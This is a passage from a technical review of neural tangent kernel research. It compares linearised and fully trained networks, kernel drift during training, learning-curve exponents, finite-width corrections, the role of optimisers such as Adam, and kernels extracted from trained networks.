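Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, compared the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet with versions linearised at their starting weights. On CIFAR-10, LeNet scored 62.5% and its linearised version 42.3%. At 60 times the width, they scored 78.8% and 65.6%. On MNIST digits, the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 0.5. AlexNet, trained to distinguish ten kinds of snake, scored 18.6 points higher than its linearised version at normal width and 17.8 points higher at four times the width.

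The linearised models also fitted their training data badly, so these gaps do not measure generalisation alone. Fitting ten outputs on 50,000 images means satisfying 500,000 equations, and standard LeNet has only about 60,000 weights. Even in the wider networks, the gradient features had a low effective rank, which slows the fit.

On CIFAR-10, Samarin and colleagues trained LeNet networks with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Over the first 30 epochs (passes through the training set), weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight to about a tenth of its starting value, enough to take the networks out of the kernel regime.

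### How far and how early the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the tangent kernel of ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, during 200 epochs of training. Their distance between kernel matrices ignores overall scale, so the uniform shrinking that weight decay causes at infinite width would not count as change. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then more slowly, at a roughly constant speed. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown is not just an effect of lowering the learning rate late in training.

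They also stopped ordinary training at various epochs, linearised the network and continued training the linearised model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the test error of linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as full training. However, a linearised model keeps the function the network has already learned, so its accuracy does not measure the kernel alone.

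Even with the smallest usable learning rate, ordinary training in the first few epochs ended with a lower error than linearised training from the same point. Large steps are therefore not the only reason early training departs from a fixed kernel.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute the idea that the kernel changes quickly and then settles. They extracted the kernel at many points in training and fitted each one to the training set from scratch, without using the network's learned function. The kernel's test error stayed almost constant for about 140 batches, roughly half an epoch, then fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes until late in training. An error that halves each time the training time quadruples, for example, gives such a line, but on ordinary axes it looks like a sudden drop followed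 by a plateau. The results are compatible with the measurements of Fort and colleagues, but suggest that useful features keep forming throughout training.

### Learning curves

Comparing accuracy at only one sample size can miss a difference that grows with more data, so Vyas and colleagues measured how test error falls with the number of training images n. They fitted a power law, error ∝ n^(−β), for a convolutional network in NTK scaling. The task was to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10.

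| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network kept its advantage under different learning rates, batch sizes, momentum values and stopping rules. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. These tests did not vary weight decay, so they show an advantage of feature learning but not how much of that advantage comes from weight decay.

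With 4,000 training images, the network's test error first fell with width and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The test error of the finite network's kernel at initialization approached the same value from above. In NTK scaling, the kernel is thus the correct limit, but the networks with the lowest test error in this experiment had an intermediate width.

When the kernel of a network trained on n images was refitted to those images, it performed about as well as the network. But a kernel frozen after training on 16,000 images improved slowly with more data, with an exponent of 0.103. The network's faster improvement depends on features that continue to change as the training set grows.

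### Corrections in one over the width

Theorists have tried to extend the fixed-kernel theory to finite networks by treating the kernel's movement as a small correction. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, start from the fact that the errors e change at a rate set by the tangent kernel K₂. The kernel K₂ changes at a rate set by a further kernel K₃, which compares three inputs at a time, and so on:

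dKᵣ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ Kᵣ₊₁(·, xᵢ) eᵢ.

At large width m, each kernel in the hierarchy is smaller than the one before it. Huang and Yau prove that K₂ changes at a rate of order 1/m, up to logarithms and a factor that grows with time. Earlier proofs bounded the change only by order 1/√m. At a width of 2,048, 1/m is about 0.05% and 1/√m is about 2%. Setting the change in Kₚ to zero for some p gives a finite set of equations. With p = 2 this is the fixed-kernel theory, and a larger p describes the kernel's change more accurately.

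The theorem covers smooth activations, a limited training time and gradient flow without weight decay. To guarantee that training fits the data, it needs a width of order n³, about 10¹⁴ for the CIFAR-10 training set. Vyas and colleagues also found that the higher-order kernels of a practical network change significantly during training, so corrections that treat them as constant may not be enough.

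Depth can make the corrections larger. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study fully connected ReLU networks with d layers of width m at the start of training. They prove that the average of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the average of K(x, x), which would be 1 if the kernel were not random, lies within constant factors of exp(5d/m). The exponential is about 1.01 for four layers of 2,048 units and about 148 when the depth equals the width. The average change in the kernel at the first training step contains the same exponential, so the kernel of a very deep network need not be fixed even if the network is very wide.

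The networks of Lee and colleagues are too shallow for this effect to matter much. Calculations for other cases are still under way. For example, *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026) derives the leading 1/width equations for networks that start from orthogonal weight matrices.

### Is the optimiser responsible?

Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that fixed features are not enough to explain why infinite-width kernels perform poorly, and that the optimiser is at least partly the cause.

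The theoretical part writes an infinitely wide model as an average over neurons,

f(x) = E[M(ω) g(x; ω)],

where ω stands for a neuron's hidden weights, g for its output and M for its output weight. Training the hidden weights moves the neurons and so changes their density. But the density and M enter the average only as a product. One can therefore leave every neuron in place and adjust M instead, raising it where neurons would have gathered and lowering it where they would have left. If the starting density is positive everywhere, every useful neuron already exists. Sernau concludes that one can freeze the hidden weights without affecting the quality of the final model, and argues that gradient descent on M alone can find the same improvements.

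The construction shows which functions the frozen model can represent, but not how large M must be. Suppose training would halve the standard deviation of 100 hidden weights per neuron. The construction imitates this with frozen neurons by including in M the ratio of the new density to the old one, and the average square of this ratio is about 10¹⁸. A smaller M may represent the same function, but for a single ReLU neuron in three or more dimensions, even the smallest possible M gives an infinite kernel norm. A model with frozen features that fits a finite sample will therefore usually find a different function with a smaller kernel norm. The argument about gradient descent concerns only whether the training loss can fall, and many functions with the same training loss differ on new inputs.

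Standard tangent kernels describe SGD, whereas most successful networks use optimisers closer to Adam, which combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. Adam has no convenient infinite-width limit because of these separate step sizes. Sernau's variant, ADAM*, averages the squared gradients over all the neurons, so each output has one step size. The trained model is then still a weighted sum of kernel functions K(x, xᵢ), with coefficients that incorporate the momentum and step sizes.

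Sernau trained a six-layer Transformer for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text, replacing its fully connected blocks with one of several alternatives. The standard kernel model had a higher final loss than a block with a frozen first layer, although neither can learn features. The ADAM* kernel closely tracked the frozen block at many widths. This is good evidence that the optimiser matters when features are fixed, but not that features are unimportant, because Sernau leaves the predicted match with a fully trained block at infinite width to future work.

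The optimiser cannot explain the gaps on CIFAR-10 in the study by Lee and colleagues, who trained their networks with SGD and computed the kernel predictions exactly, without an optimiser. Fitting the kernel model with ADAM* would not change its predictions much. With the squared loss and an invertible kernel matrix, only one weighted sum of the kernel functions fits the training data exactly, so SGD and ADAM* reach the same function if run for long enough.

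The choice of optimiser can matter when training stops before the model has fitted its data. This happens in language modelling, and it happened with the linearised pooled network, which had still not fitted CIFAR-10 after ten million steps. In such cases the optimiser would explain why a kernel model learns slowly, but not why a network that fits its data generalises better than the kernel.

### Kernels taken after training

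Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use the tangent kernel to analyse a trained network rather than to predict its behaviour beforehand. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) trained a network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition, with an average error of 2.11 kelvin. Ridge regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained network's kernel and 21.7 kelvin with the starting kernel. The average transition temperature was 17.5 kelvin, so predicting zero for every compound would have done about as well as the starting kernel. The starting kernel's large error may partly reflect numerical problems or a badly chosen penalty.

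The trained kernel had also become much simpler. Two directions accounted for 92% of the variation in its features across the compounds, although the inputs have 120 coordinates. It placed close together two materials that share no elements but belong to the same unusual class of metals. Kernel regression thus recovers most of what the network learned, but only when it uses the trained network's kernel.

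In a particle-physics application, *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) finds that the kernel after 100 epochs already captures most of the improvement in the central prediction. Further training mainly changes the uncertainty where there are no data. On CIFAR-10, *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) compares the usual kernel with one from very deep networks only 20 units wide. After training, regression with the deep kernel was significantly more accurate.

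Lauditi and colleagues, whose analysis with weight decay was described earlier, compute the adapted kernel from equations instead of extracting it from a trained network. Their adapted kernels had lower test loss than fixed kernels on benchmark data sets. They note that there is still no complete theory of when a trained network matches its final kernel.

Recent tests of the original fixed-kernel theory have been less favourable. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and to its kernel and found that the prediction errors did not change in matching ways. They also found that the tangent kernel did about as well as a kernel that ignores training. Similarly, Lee and colleagues had found that on CIFAR-10 the kernel for training only the output layer usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel.

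Average error can also hide the difference that features make. *Kernel Reboot* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) removed a disc from a photograph of flowers and filled the gap separately with a small network and with kernel regression. The network produced flowers and the kernel produced a blur, yet the kernel had the lower pixel error, partly because the network trained for only 1,000 steps.

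The loss function also matters. Lee and colleagues used the squared loss, but most classifiers use cross-entropy. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) trains a fully connected network of width 2,000 on six points with cross-entropy, and doesn't mention a penalty. The network's outputs and tangent kernel both diverge during training. As with the logistic loss, the weights can keep growing after the network classifies every point correctly. Weight decay stops this growth, but it also takes the network out of the kernel regime.
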